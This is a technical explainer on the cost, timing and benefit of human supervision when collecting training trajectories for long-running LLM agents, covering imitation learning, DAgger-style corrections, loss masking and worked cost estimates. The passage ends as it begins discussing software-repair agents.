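# Human guidance in collecting training data for long-running LLM agents: cost, timing and benefit

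## How agents are trained and where people enter

People guide the collection of training data for LLM agents by steering, correcting or judging an agent's attempts at a task, so that the records of those attempts make better examples to train on. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. An LLM agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop. The model writes an output, such as a search query or a command, other software executes it, and the result is added to the text the model reads before writing again. Developers use these agents to repair software, search the web and run machine-learning experiments, some of which last for days.

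Agents learn long tasks largely from records of earlier attempts, but good records are scarce. An expert would need days to produce one by hand, and agents rarely produce one without help. A possible compromise is to let the agent work and have a person step in occasionally. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a model can learn from a record.

### Turns, trajectories and rollouts

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write one attempt at a task as a sequence:

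τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T)

The first item, o₀, is the task description. Each a is one complete output of the model, and each later o is what the environment (the files, programs and websites that the agent works on) returned. A turn, or step, is one output and the reply to it. The model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the environment doesn't change until the output is complete. The whole sequence is the trajectory. A rollout is letting an agent attempt a task to produce a trajectory. Terms vary between papers. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a training framework, calls the complete execution of a task an "episode", and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the record a "trace".

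Everything up to turn t forms the history hₜ, which is the agent's situation. The environment usually contains much more, and Luo and colleagues point out that the agent need not observe the environment's full state. For example, a manual the agent has never opened has no effect on its next turn. Given the history, the model assigns a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to every output it could write. Researchers call this rule π the policy, and training changes it.

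### A run that goes wrong in its second hour

In an invented example, an agent has 30 hours and eight graphics processors to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, better at solving visual puzzles. The agent fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new examples, using the open-source library LLaMA Factory. The central mistake in the example comes from a footnote in *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Apollo, a system for part-time human guidance of long runs.

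The mistake concerns the chat template, a script that turns a list of messices into the string a model reads, with markers for where each speaker begins. The markers differ between models. The library's table of supported models lists `qwen2_vl` as the template for Qwen2.5-VL, `qwen3_vl` for the newer Qwen3-VL, and `qwen` for the text-only Qwen2 models. In the second hour, the agent writes the configuration file for the training job without having opened this table, and enters `qwen3_vl`.

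Suppose the job starts and no error message appears. Template mistakes usually go unreported in this way. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) describes a wrong chat format as a "silent error", which raises no exception and only makes the model perform much worse. Training ends at hour 14, and the new model scores lower on the puzzles than the original did. In its next output, the agent attributes the low score to weak training examples. It spends six hours producing better ones, trains again with the same configuration file, and at hour 30 submits a model that is no better.

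### Four ways to train an agent

A training method needs situations, and it needs some signal about what to do in them. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, put the common methods into one formula on that basis. Leaving aside an optional term that restrains the size of the update, each method adjusts the policy to increase the average of

w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

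where s is a situation, a is an action in it, and w is a weight that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that action, or away from it if w is negative. The methods differ in where s and a come from and in how they set w.

In behaviour cloning, an expert, either a person or a stronger model, does the task and the model learns to copy the expert's actions. The expert supplies both the situations and the right actions, and every action has weight 1. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) calls cloning the most common way to pass an agent's abilities from a large model to a small one. The signal is rich because every token of every action is a target. But the model trains only on situations the expert reached, and its own mistakes will lead it into others. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

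Rejection sampling replaces the expert with an automatic filter. A model attempts each task many times, an automatic check (for software, usually a set of tests) identifies the successful attempts, and developers train on those as if an expert had written them. Both the situations and the actions in the data come from the model that makes the attempts. This can be the model being trained, but for coding agents, according to *CodeScout* (2026), many developers sample from a stronger model and train a smaller one on its successes. No one checks individual actions, so developers train on every step of a successful attempt, including detours and mistakes. They would discard a failed attempt such as the 30-hour run in full, however sensible some of its steps were.

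Reinforcement learning from a final score uses failed attempts as well as successful ones. The agent in training supplies the situations and actions, and the environment returns one score, R(τ), at the end of each attempt. Training raises the expected score. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If four attempts score 60, 20, 20 and 20, the average is 30, so every turn of the best attempt gets the same positive weight and every turn of the others gets the same negative weight (GRPO also rescales the differences). *TRACE* (2026) objects that such a signal can rank whole attempts but does not separate useful tool calls from harmful ones within an attempt. Some methods therefore train a second network, a critic, to estimate how promising each situation is and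 divide the credit more finely. Even with a critic, nobody supplies a correct action, so if none of the attempts used `qwen2_vl`, training has no instance of it to reinforce.

In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, supplies actions or corrections, and another model, called the student, trains on them. When the teacher does the tasks and the student copies it, distillation is behaviour cloning with a model as the expert. On-policy data are data from situations that the model in training reached by its own actions. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines on-policy distillation as training with teacher guidance on trajectories that the student generated. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the two kinds of distillation in experiments where they differ only in which model generates the training trajectory.

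The teacher can guide the student by grading its output. The algorithm compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each token of that output, which requires access to the teacher's internal probabilities. Alternatively, the teacher can write out the action it would have taken in the student's situation, and the student trains on that. This second method needs only text from the teacher. It is the core of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the older algorithm that Li and colleagues adapt to LLM agents. A person who corrects a running agent does much the same job as the DAgger teacher, because in both cases a more competent teacher supplies the action for a situation that the agent brought about.

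### Loss masking

Records that contain corrections also contain the corrected mistakes, and a model that clones the whole record will learn the mistakes too. Loss masking keeps a step in the context during training without teaching the model to reproduce it. Four steps from the first hour of the 30-hour run, before the agent has touched the configuration file, serve as an example.

| Step | The agent's action | What the environment returned | Weight |
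|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the data folder | The names of its subfolders | 1 |
| 2 | Starts the conversion script with a wrong file path | "File not found" | 0 |
| 3 | Searches the disk for the file | The correct path | 1 |
| 4 | Starts the script with the correct path | The converted puzzles | 1 |

The loss is the quantity that training drives down, here the sum of −wₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) over the steps. With these weights it comes to

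−log π(a₁ | h₁) − log π(a₃ | h₃) − log π(a₄ | h₄)

Step 2 has no term of its own, but it remains in the histories h₃ and h₄ along with its error message. The model is therefore trained to search and try again after the error, but never to produce the wrong path. If the developers had cut step 2 from the record, there would have been no reason for the search in step 3. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to failed attempts by coding agents. A critic model labels each step, and harmful steps get weight 0 while all others get weight 1. The environment's replies always get weight 0 because the model did not write them.

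Masking a mistaken step, by giving it a weight of 0, leaves the model's tendency to make that mistake roughly unchanged, whereas a negative weight in reinforcement learning reduces it. A person or program also has to decide which steps to mask, and the model learns to copy any subtle errors they miss.

### Ordinary errors and drift points

The wrong file path was an ordinary error. It produced a message, and the agent fixed it two steps later without outside help. This is called self-recovery. Ordinary errors can be much larger. In an illustrative case from Luo and colleagues, a coding agent replaces an outdated function throughout a repository, the full test suite exposes the damage, and the agent rolls back the change and makes a local repair instead.

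A drift point is the step at which a run leaves a promising course and is unlikely to return without help. Whether a mistake is a drift point depends on whether anything later in the run leads the agent back to the cause, so its size is a poor guide. The coding agent's bad patch affected a whole repository, but the test suite led the agent back to it. Choosing the `qwen3_vl` template changed only a few characters in one file, yet it was a drift point. The low score at hour 14 could have led the agent back to the template, but the score had many other possible explanations, and the agent acted on a wrong one.

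The notation of Ren and colleagues allows a sharper statement. They define the value of a history as

V(h) = E[R(τ) | hₜ = h]

the average final score if the agent continues on its own from h. Such an average already includes every repair that the agent would make unaided. An error that it will soon fix therefore hardly lowers V, while a drift point lowers it a lot. Suppose that the agent would average 50 points from the history just before it writes the configuration file and 10 points from the history just after: then the file is where the run drifted.

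On this reading, whether a line is a drift point depends on the agent, since a model that habitually checks its template would recover from the same line. It also depends on the time left. An agent that would find the fault after a day of searching can still finish a week-long task, but not a 30-hour one. V is an average over possible futures, and a supervisor sees at most one of them, so at hour 2 the supervisor has to judge whether the run has drifted, because the screen can't show it directly.

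### What a person can contribute

Human input takes four main forms, which ask different things of the person and leave different things in the record.

A full demonstration requires the most human work. An engineer looks up the template, writes the configuration file, prepares the puzzles, waits for the training job and submits the model, while software records every action. The log of commands doesn't contain the reasoning behind them, so developers have to reconstruct it afterward, as Fu and colleagues note of this kind of data. The model can learn every part of the job from this record by cloning. But a demonstration without mistakes doesn't show the model how to recover from one, such as choosing the wrong template.

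In a takeover, the supervisor acts in place of the agent for a while and then hands back control. For example, at hour 3 the engineer stops the training job, changes `qwen3_vl` to `qwen2_vl`, restarts the job and leaves. She has to know the fix and make it herself, either with the agent's own tools or in a form that developers can convert into agent actions. The record then contains the right action in a situation the agent created, and developers can train the model to imitate that action while masking the agent's faulty step. Unless she adds a comment, the record won't include the reason for the change.

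When a person gives written advice, the agent still carries out the work. The engineer types that the template does not fit this model and that the agent should consult the table of supported models before it writes a configuration. This takes only a sentence or two, although the agent may misread it. The agent produces the corrective steps itself, so they are already in the right format for training. However, the advice remains in the history, so the model practises what to do after such a message, and it may not receive one once deployed. Advice is therefore more useful for training when it applies beyond the current task. "Consult the table" prompts the agent to look something up before it acts, a habit worth copying in runs that don't involve Qwen models, whereas "Use `qwen2_vl`" settles only one line of one file.

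Rating happens after the run is over. The engineer reads the finished trajectory and gives it a score, say 5 out of 100, that rejection sampling or reinforcement learning can use. She can also weight individual steps, giving 0 to the configuration file and perhaps to the six hours of work on new examples. She can do this whenever it suits her, and she doesn't need to know the right template as long as she can tell that this one was wrong. But the trajectory doesn't contain the right template, and changing the weights can't add it.

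Only takeovers and advice are interventions, meaning inputs during a run that change what the agent does next. They require human attention time, which is the minutes a person spends watching and correcting, not the hours the run lasts. Changing one line of a file takes the engineer a minute, but to change it at hour 3 she must be looking at hour 3, and in a 30-hour run she will find nothing to correct most times she looks.

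## What supervision costs when a task lasts days

An employer pays for the checks at which the engineer finds nothing, for her corrections, and for the runs that fail in spite of them. The human cost of one usable trajectory is therefore

H = w × (c × m + i × n) / f

Here w is her hourly wage, c is the number of checks in a run, m is the hours one check takes, i is the number of interventions, n is the hours one intervention takes, and f is the share of runs that developers keep for training. Every run also uses compute, meaning processor time and fees for calling the model, whether or not anyone keeps the result. If G is the compute bill for one run, the full cost is

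C = (w × (c × m + i × n) + G) / f

The cost of each usable run is the cost per run divided by f, the share of runs worth keeping, so cheaper supervision saves nothing if it halves both.

### Pricing the 30-hour run

The prices and success rates that follow are hypothetical. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and a graphics processor (GPU) costs $2 an hour. A 30-hour run on eight GPUs uses 240 GPU-hours and costs $480. Having an engineer watch the whole run would cost another $3,000.

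Now suppose the agent writes scripts for 3 hours and trains models for 27. The engineer checks every 10 minutes during the scripting and every 6 hours during the training, intervals that Fu and colleagues give as examples. That makes 18 checks in the first phase and 4 in the second. At 3 minutes each, the 22 checks take 66 minutes. If the agent entered a wrong template in the second hour, the engineer could notice it within 10 minutes.

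Those 66 minutes cover only the time the engineer spends paying attention, and the employer may have to pay for more. The engineer can't do much other work in the seven free minutes between checks, so the employer probably has to pay for all 3 hours of scripting unless the engineer supervises several runs at once. That would raise the cost of a run by up to $210. The rest of the example counts only attention time.

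Rejection sampling avoids the wage bill altogether. But divide the run into 20 stages, such as converting the puzzles or writing the configuration file, and suppose that the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, including any errors it repairs itself. If one bad stage is enough to spoil the result, the chance of a good run is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115

or about 1 in 87. At 240 GPU-hours per attempt, a success costs about 20,800 GPU-hours on average. One machine with eight GPUs would need 108 days to produce it, and even after 87 attempts there is a 36% chance of having no success at all.

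With these numbers, an average run contains four bad stages. Suppose the engineer spends 6 minutes on each and rescues nine out of ten. The success rate per stage rises to 98%, and the success rate for a whole run to about 67% (0.98²⁰). The four interventions bring the total human time to 90 minutes. The table's figures for continuous watching are generous, since they are based on engineers repairing every failure.

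| Method | Expert time per run | Human cost per run | Compute per run | Share of runs kept | Cost per usable trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | 30 hours | $3,000 | $480 | 100% | $3,480 |
| 22 checks, 4 interventions | 90 minutes | $150 | $480 | 67% | about $940 |
| No supervision | none | $0 | $480 | 1.2% | about $41,600 |

Part-time supervision is the better option here mainly because it saves compute. Paying the engineer $150 raises the share of good runs almost sixtyfold, and GPUs still account for three-quarters of the remaining cost.

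The advantage depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. If it got 99% of stages right unaided, 82% of its runs would succeed, and each success would cost about $590. With the same schedule of checks, each success would cost about $600. So in this example supervision stops saving money once the agent completes roughly four in five runs by itself. Better agents reach that point on longer tasks, but their success rate still falls as tasks grow. An agent that gets 99% of stages right would complete a 100-stage task only 37% of the time.

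Stages in the example fail independently, but real failures probably cluster. An agent that never opens the table of templates will enter the wrong template in most of its attempts, and running more attempts will barely help. Results from *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that failures cluster. The benchmark has 20 machine-learning research tasks, most with eight GPUs and a limit of 24 or 48 hours, and scores the work on a scale where the reference solution gets about 80 points. Of the 80 final scores from four 2025 models, 38 were zero and five were above 80 points. GPT-5 scored zero on 14 tasks but 92 and 88 on two that involved building a visual-reasoning workflow. A developer collecting data on tasks like these would get good trajectories cheaply from a few tasks and none from many others.

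Newer models would surely do better on these 20 tasks, so the counts indicate the pattern but not today's success rates. If every attempt used 48 hours on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours, one success in 87 attempts would mean about 33,000 GPU-hours per usable trajectory. The agents usually stopped far earlier. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the four, worked for an average of 5.1 hours per task and cost $33 in model fees.

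### What people charge and what recordings cost

The $100 wage is a guess, because the published rates are for a different kind of worker. *TRAIL* (2025), a dataset of agent logs with labelled errors, paid people with computer-science expertise $12.66 per log. Each log took them 30 to 40 minutes, so they earned $19 to $25 an hour. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on simulating users, reports a rate of 50 RMB an hour, roughly $7, for annotators with about a year of experience in labelling AI data. Someone who can debug a training job presumably costs several times more. At $25 an hour, part-time supervision in the example would cost about $775 per usable trajectory and continuous watching $1,230, so the ranking doesn't depend on the guess.

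Figures for total spending are even rougher. The feature article *Feeding the machine* reports that investors and industry insiders estimate it at over $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from about five companies, but says no good statistics exist. A recruitment company's guide, *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, says each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year. It credits this figure to TIME, via micro1, a company that sells such data. At that rate, five laboratories would spend only about half of the first estimate. Both figures cover human data in general, and the share spent on guidance for agents is unknown.

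Recordings of people using computers are easier to price, and they can be very cheap when the tasks are short. For *OpenCUA* (2025), students, annotation companies and crowd workers recorded 22,000 tasks in six months, at about ten an hour. The annotation cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task. A model then reconstructed the reasoning behind the actions for about $0.60 more per task, bringing the whole dataset to about $32,000.

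Recordings take much more human time when somebody has to design the tasks carefully and check the results. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, commissioned 850 recordings to test automatic judges of computer use. The recordings last 166 hours, an average of 12 minutes each. According to the vendor, they took 6,077.5 person-hours, or 7.15 hours each, with 4 hours spent on annotation and 3.15 on successive reviews. The original estimate was 1,960 hours, and the overrun came from extra review passes. Even then, reviewers couldn't settle whether 327 of the recordings correctly followed their instructions, which left 523.

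That is about 37 person-hours per recorded hour. This ratio shouldn't be applied to a 30-hour demonstration, because the annotators in this project had to invent pairs of nearly identical tasks, and the time spent inventing and reviewing tasks doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the recording. But the recorded time is only a minimum. An engineer who demonstrates the 30-hour task can leave the training job alone for hours, but someone still has to write the task, record the work and verify the outcome.

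Models can generate short trajectories for much less money than people can. *AgentSynth* (2025) estimates that three human-built agent datasets took about 2, 4.4 and 17 hours of labour per task, which comes to between $4 and $425 at assumed wages of $2 to $25 an hour. Its own automatic pipeline produces a computer-use trajectory for about $0.60. Research tasks don't offer the same saving. One attempt by Claude Sonnet 4 cost over fifty times as much in fees, before any GPU time, and most attempts weren't good enough to copy.

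For such tasks, the largest labor cost may come before any run starts. Wu and colleagues employed 13 annotators, who spent between 3 days and 2 weeks on each task reproducing the result of a published paper, preparing the agent's working directory and writing the code that scores its answer. Two of the researchers then fitted the tasks into a common platform. Fu and colleagues describe a similar workload for the 18 training tasks on which they collected guided runs. Counting only working days, 3 days to 2 weeks is 24 to 80 hours, or $2,400 to $8,000 per task at the illustrative wage.

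The cost model also needs a term for building the task. If building a task costs K and developers keep N trajectories from it, each trajectory costs an extra K/N. With one trajectory per task, building the task costs more than the whole guided run. With ten, it adds $240 to $800 to the cost of each trajectory, but ten runs of one task give a model less varied training data than one run of each of ten tasks.

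In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) reused each human-corrected plan across several website designs. They built six versions of each of three websites, in the styles of different eras. People corrected a written plan for each goal on one version only, and a teacher agent then followed the plans on all six. The agent succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks, so each plan produced almost six trajectories on average. This worked because the goal and the answer stayed the same when the page design changed. A plan for improving one model on visual puzzles wouldn't transfer as easily to another research problem.

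### What a bigger budget does not buy

More money can buy more hours and more GPUs, but it does less to increase the supply of experts, shorten the delay before feedback, make long logs easier to read or raise the small number of examples that a month of work yields.

The engineer in the example is useful only because she knows, or quickly suspects, that the template is wrong. An ordinary annotator wouldn't gain that knowledge by being paid more. In *Mercor*, a February 2026 profile of a company that supplies experts to AI developers, Kim writes that laboratories need thousands of domain specialists and that traditional recruiting firms take months to find them. The profile comes from an investment firm's research site, which may have reason to stress the shortage. Still, people who can supervise machine-learning research can usually do the research themselves, so every hour of supervision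 takes an hour from other research. Higher pay can draw them from other employers much faster than it can increase their number.

Feedback is slow because experiments take a long time. In the original 30-hour run, the first score arrived at hour 14. More processors may shorten a training job, but the agent can't sensibly choose its second experiment before the first has finished. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, agents took over 11 hours to reach their best results, compared with about 1.75 hours on PaperBench, an earlier benchmark in which agents reproduce published papers. A supervisor who gives poor advice may not find out until the next day, and by then she may have given the same advice in other runs.

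Long logs are hard to read correctly, even for people with plenty of time. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science examined failed agent runs averaging 156 steps. They looked in each run for the earliest decisive error that was never repaired. In the final labels, this error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The students had the complete history, the result of the automatic evaluation and machine-written summaries to help them navigate. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time.

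A supervisor who checks every ten minutes has much less to read at a time, but she doesn't yet know whether the run will fail. Three minutes may be enough to notice an error message but not to trace a bad assumption back through a night's work. Paying for a second reader helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues needed two experts to settle disagreements, and final checks removed 60 of 1,200 runs, some because nobody could resolve what had gone wrong. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that TRAIL's paid annotators were also inconsistent. They marked related errors in different places, and some of their written justifications contradicted the text they had marked.

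Long tasks also yield few runs. A machine that does nothing but 30-hour runs completes 24 in a month, of which the example's developers would keep 16. The OpenCUA project averaged about 3,700 short recordings a month. Developers who rent ten machines and find enough supervisors can keep 160 long runs a month, but they don't get more rounds of learning, because runs that start together use the same version of the agent and the same ideas about how to guide it. The developers have to wait for those runs to end before they can retrain the agent and see which mistakes it makes next.

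Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAADBench*, a benchmark for detecting errors in multi-agent systems, that recorded runs go out of date because the errors in them are specific to the model that made them. Their tests support this, since five models failed at different kinds of action and the stronger ones were not better at everything. Slow collection is a particular problem for on-policy corrections, which are meant to fit the agent's current mistakes. By the time a team has gathered a few hundred corrected runs, it may have switched to a newer model with different weaknesses.

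### From days to months

Suppose the example lasted 30 days instead of 30 hours, with 24 times as many stages. The same pattern of checks would take 27 hours of attention, or $2,700, and the GPUs would cost $11,520. A large laboratory could afford both, but very few runs would succeed. With 480 stages and a 98% success rate at each, even after the engineer's corrections, about one run in 16,000 would succeed. To keep two-thirds of the runs, as before, she could miss only about one bad stage in 240, instead of one in ten.

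Real projects can recover from errors because people go back and redo work. The platform that Wu and colleagues built can save the complete state of a run and restart from any saved point. An engineer who discovers on day 20 that the data are wrong can return to day 12 and lose eight days rather than the whole month. But she first has to work out that the error entered after day 12, and Zhang and colleagues' annotators often disagreed on this kind of judgement. Developers can also keep the good parts of a failed run for training. Both measures make the success of the whole run less important, and guided collection over months probably depends on them.

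These are extrapolations, since none of the datasets above contains a month-long run. Fu and colleagues write that demonstrations become prohibitively expensive for tasks of weeks or months, which is plausible, but the interactions they describe last about 10 to 30 hours. We can't tell from those how often a supervisor would need to intervene in week three, or whether she would still remember why the agent made its choices in week one.

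Even the cost of the alternative, a person doing the task alone, is uncertain. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which web agents gather information and organise it in documents, has no controlled human baseline. Its estimate of 3 hours per task comes from the edit history of documents that annotators made while building the benchmark. The method counts pauses of less than an hour as work and leaves out editing by anyone but the main annotator. At 3 hours per task and $15 an hour, one controlled attempt at each of the 110 tasks would cost $4,950 before platform fees. For research tasks, Wu and colleagues report that building a task takes 3 days to 2 weeks, but an expert might need more or less time than that to solve it. Timing one expert on a month-long task would take about 160 working hours, cost $16,000 at the example's wage of $100 an hour, and produce only one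 measurement.

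## Whether corrections to an agent's own runs teach more than demonstrations

A model trained only to imitate demonstrations has no examples of how to act in the situations its own mistakes create. Corrections to the agent's own runs supply those examples. Their advantage over demonstrations depends on how much the unfamiliar situations hurt the agent's performance and how much a correction costs.

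### How small errors add up

Suppose a cloned agent departs from the expert's choice with probability e at each step, as long as it is in a situation the expert could have reached. Let a task have T steps, each worth one point, and assume the worst about errors: after the first one the agent is lost and earns nothing more. A first error at step t then costs T − t + 1 points. The chance that the first error falls on any particular step is at most e, so the expected loss is at most

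e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2

or roughly half of eT². With e = 0.001, a 100-step task loses about 5 points and a 200-step task about 20, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, described this compounding of errors and proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. The cause is covariate shift, because e describes the agent's behaviour in the expert's situations and the agent doesn't stay in them.

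Now suppose that a single error lowers the score by at most u points. The agent makes about eT errors, so it loses at most about ueT points. With u = 3, this limit is 0.3 points for the 100-step task and 0.6 for the 200-step task.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) made this second argument precise in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They define u as the most that one wrong action can add to a run's total loss if the expert performs every later step. The argument compares a series of runs. The expert performs all T steps of the first run, and in each later run the agent takes over one more step, starting from the beginning. Each takeover changes who chooses one action, in a situation that the agent's earlier actions produced. With probability e the agent's action differs from the expert's, which adds at most u to the loss because the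 expert still performs the remaining steps. After T takeovers the agent performs the whole run, and its loss exceeds the expert's by at most ueT on average.

In the 30-hour run, an engineer who took over just after the agent chose the wrong template could fix the error in a minute, so the error has a small u even though the agent alone would lose the whole run to it. The same error at hour 29 has a large u, because nobody could retrain the model in the remaining hour.

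The argument holds only if e is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches. Behavioral cloning makes the error rate low in the situations the expert reached, but guarantees little about the error rate in other situations.

### The DAgger loop

DAgger lowers the error rate in the agent's own situations by collecting the expert's choices there. In round i, a mixture of the two policies performs the task:

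πᵢ = βᵢ π* + (1 − βᵢ) π̂ᵢ

Here π* is the expert, π̂ᵢ is the current agent, and βᵢ is the probability that the expert acts at a given step. Each round has three stages:

1. The mixture runs the task, and software records every situation it reaches.
2. The expert states what she would do in each of these situations, including those where the agent acted.
3. The developers add the new pairs of situation and expert action to all the earlier ones and train the next agent on the whole collection.

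After the last round, the developers keep the agent that does best on a validation test. In the usual version, β₁ = 1, so the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. The averages below assume that β halves after each round and that the task has 100 steps.

| Round | β | Steps the expert performs | Steps the agent performs | Labels collected so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
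| 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 25 | 75 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 400 |

The expert performs fewer steps each time, but she still has to label all 100.

Ross and colleagues prove that one of the resulting agents does worse than the expert by at most about ueT plus a constant. Here e is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations from all the rounds together, so the model must be able to copy the expert in those situations. The average of β over the rounds must also approach zero, and the loss must be strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which it isn't for neural networks. If u is as large as T, the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

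The number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly with uT. That would be impractical for guided research runs, since a hundred rounds of 30-hour runs would take 125 days even if all the runs in a round ran in parallel. In practice, far fewer rounds have been enough. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track, with a human expert supplying the right steering for each image. Cloning didn't improve with more data because the expert's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each, or about 50 minutes of driving at roughly 1,000 images a lap and five images a second.

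In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned agent had no examples of what to do when it stood right against one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger's later rounds supplied such examples. Letting the expert act part of the time in the early rounds worked slightly better than letting the agent act alone after the first round (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long). Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert freed Mario from the obstacles, so he reached a wider variety of situations. Having an expert take over during a long agent run could have the same benefit, since hours spent in one dead end yield many near-identical situations.

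Corrections matter less when earlier actions have little influence on later situations. On a handwriting task, where the program identifies one letter at a time and uses its guess for the previous letter as an input, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### When demonstrations may be enough

The case against cloning is weaker than the T² bound makes it look. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the log loss, the −log π that developers already use to train language models. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

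J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The left side is how much less reward the clone π̂ earns on average than the expert. R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from. T doesn't appear, so if the only reward is a final score between 0 and 100, a task with 1,000 steps needs no more demonstrations than one with 100 steps, provided log |Π| stays the same. If every step earns a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T.

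The proof uses the probability p that the clone departs from the expert at any point during a run. Until the first departure both are in the same situations, so p is the same whether the clone or the expert controls the run, and covariate shift can't raise it. A departure reduces the reward by at most R, so the clone loses at most Rp on average. The log loss adds up over all the steps of a demonstration, and Foster and colleagues show that minimising it brings p down to the order of 1/n however long the task is. The older bound is still correct for a given error rate per step, e, and follows from the same argument because p is at most eT and R is at most T.

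They also prove that no interactive method can do better on every problem. In their counterexample, which has two situations and two actions, any learner loses on the order of T/n, even though the expert can recover from every mistake. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task once they put rewards on a common scale, which is consistent with the theory.

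LLM agents meet one condition of the theorem, because the same network acts at every step. If a learner needs a separate policy for each step, DAgger can still have the advantage. The other conditions are doubtful. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy, which is unlikely when a small model copies a much larger one, or when a person acts on knowledge that isn't in the agent's history. People also do the same job in different ways. When experts vary, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to have practical benefits that current theory is too coarse to explain.

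The theorem also measures data by the number of demonstrations, regardless of their length. Fifty demonstrations of a 30-hour task therefore count the same as 50 of a month-long task, even though the month-long demonstrations are much longer.

### The price of one correction

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled steps instead of whole runs. In STAGGER, their variant of DAgger, the agent performs a run, the expert labels a single step from it, and the agent updates immediately, so the expert no longer has to label 100 steps to correct one habit.

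A step in an ordinary demonstration costs one unit, and an interactive label costs C units (unrelated to the C for the full cost of a trajectory). With N interactive labels, STAGGER's loss is at most of the order of

uT × log B / N

where B is the number of policies to choose from. The same budget would buy CN demonstrated steps, or CN/T complete demonstrations. Cloning from these would lose at most on the order of

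RT × log B / (CN)

Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. If a task is worth 100 points (R) and a mistake loses at most 5 when an expert takes over right after it (u), interactive labels are the better choice as long as each costs well under 20 times as much as a demonstrated step. This is only a rough guide, because the bounds ignore constant factors. Also, u is the largest such loss at any point in the task. If the agent could at some point delete the only copy of the data, u may be as high as R, and interaction then has the better guarantee only if an interactive label costs less than a demonstrated step.

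Li and Zhang tested the idea on four simulated robots, with runs of 1,000 steps and a trained network as the expert. On several robots, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks.

They also argue for using both kinds of data. In an invented example, the expert walks along the edge of a cliff and occasionally steps onto a safe slope and back. A wrong step on the edge is fatal, but a wrong step on the slope leads to a resting place that the agent must know how to leave. The expert never visits the resting place, so demonstrations can't show the way out. An agent that learns only from corrections keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. With enough demonstrations to cover the edge and a few corrections in the resting place, the agent does as well as the expert. For a research agent, the edge might be the routine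 setup of a training job, which corrections alone would teach slowly because early runs would fail before reaching anything interesting.

Li and Zhang expect C to be at least 1, but they don't model how a supervisor usually works. The engineer reads the log once and then enters several commands, so reading accounts for most of the cost. In a footnote, they acknowledge that a short stretch of human corrections may cost less than labelling each of its steps separately, and they leave the costs of such corrections to future work.

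For the 30-hour run, C could be above or below 1. Suppose the run has 300 steps and the engineer supplies five actions in each of her four interventions. She then gives 20 corrective actions for 90 minutes of attention, including the checks that found nothing, which is 4.5 minutes per action. If she demonstrated the task herself and had to stay for all 30 hours, each of the 300 actions would take 6 minutes, and C would be 0.75. If she could do the hands-on work in 3 hours and leave during the training jobs, each action would take 36 seconds, and C would be 7.5.

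### Software agents with a stronger model as the expert

Two studies tested corrections on agents that repair software, using stronger models instead of human experts to provide the corrections. Both report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. Scores on this benchmark are now poor evidence of absolute skill, and Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) rates it "Flawed". In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems and found faulty test cases in at least 59.4% of them. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Only comparisons within each study are used here, because the models compared start from the same base model and are evaluated on the same tests.

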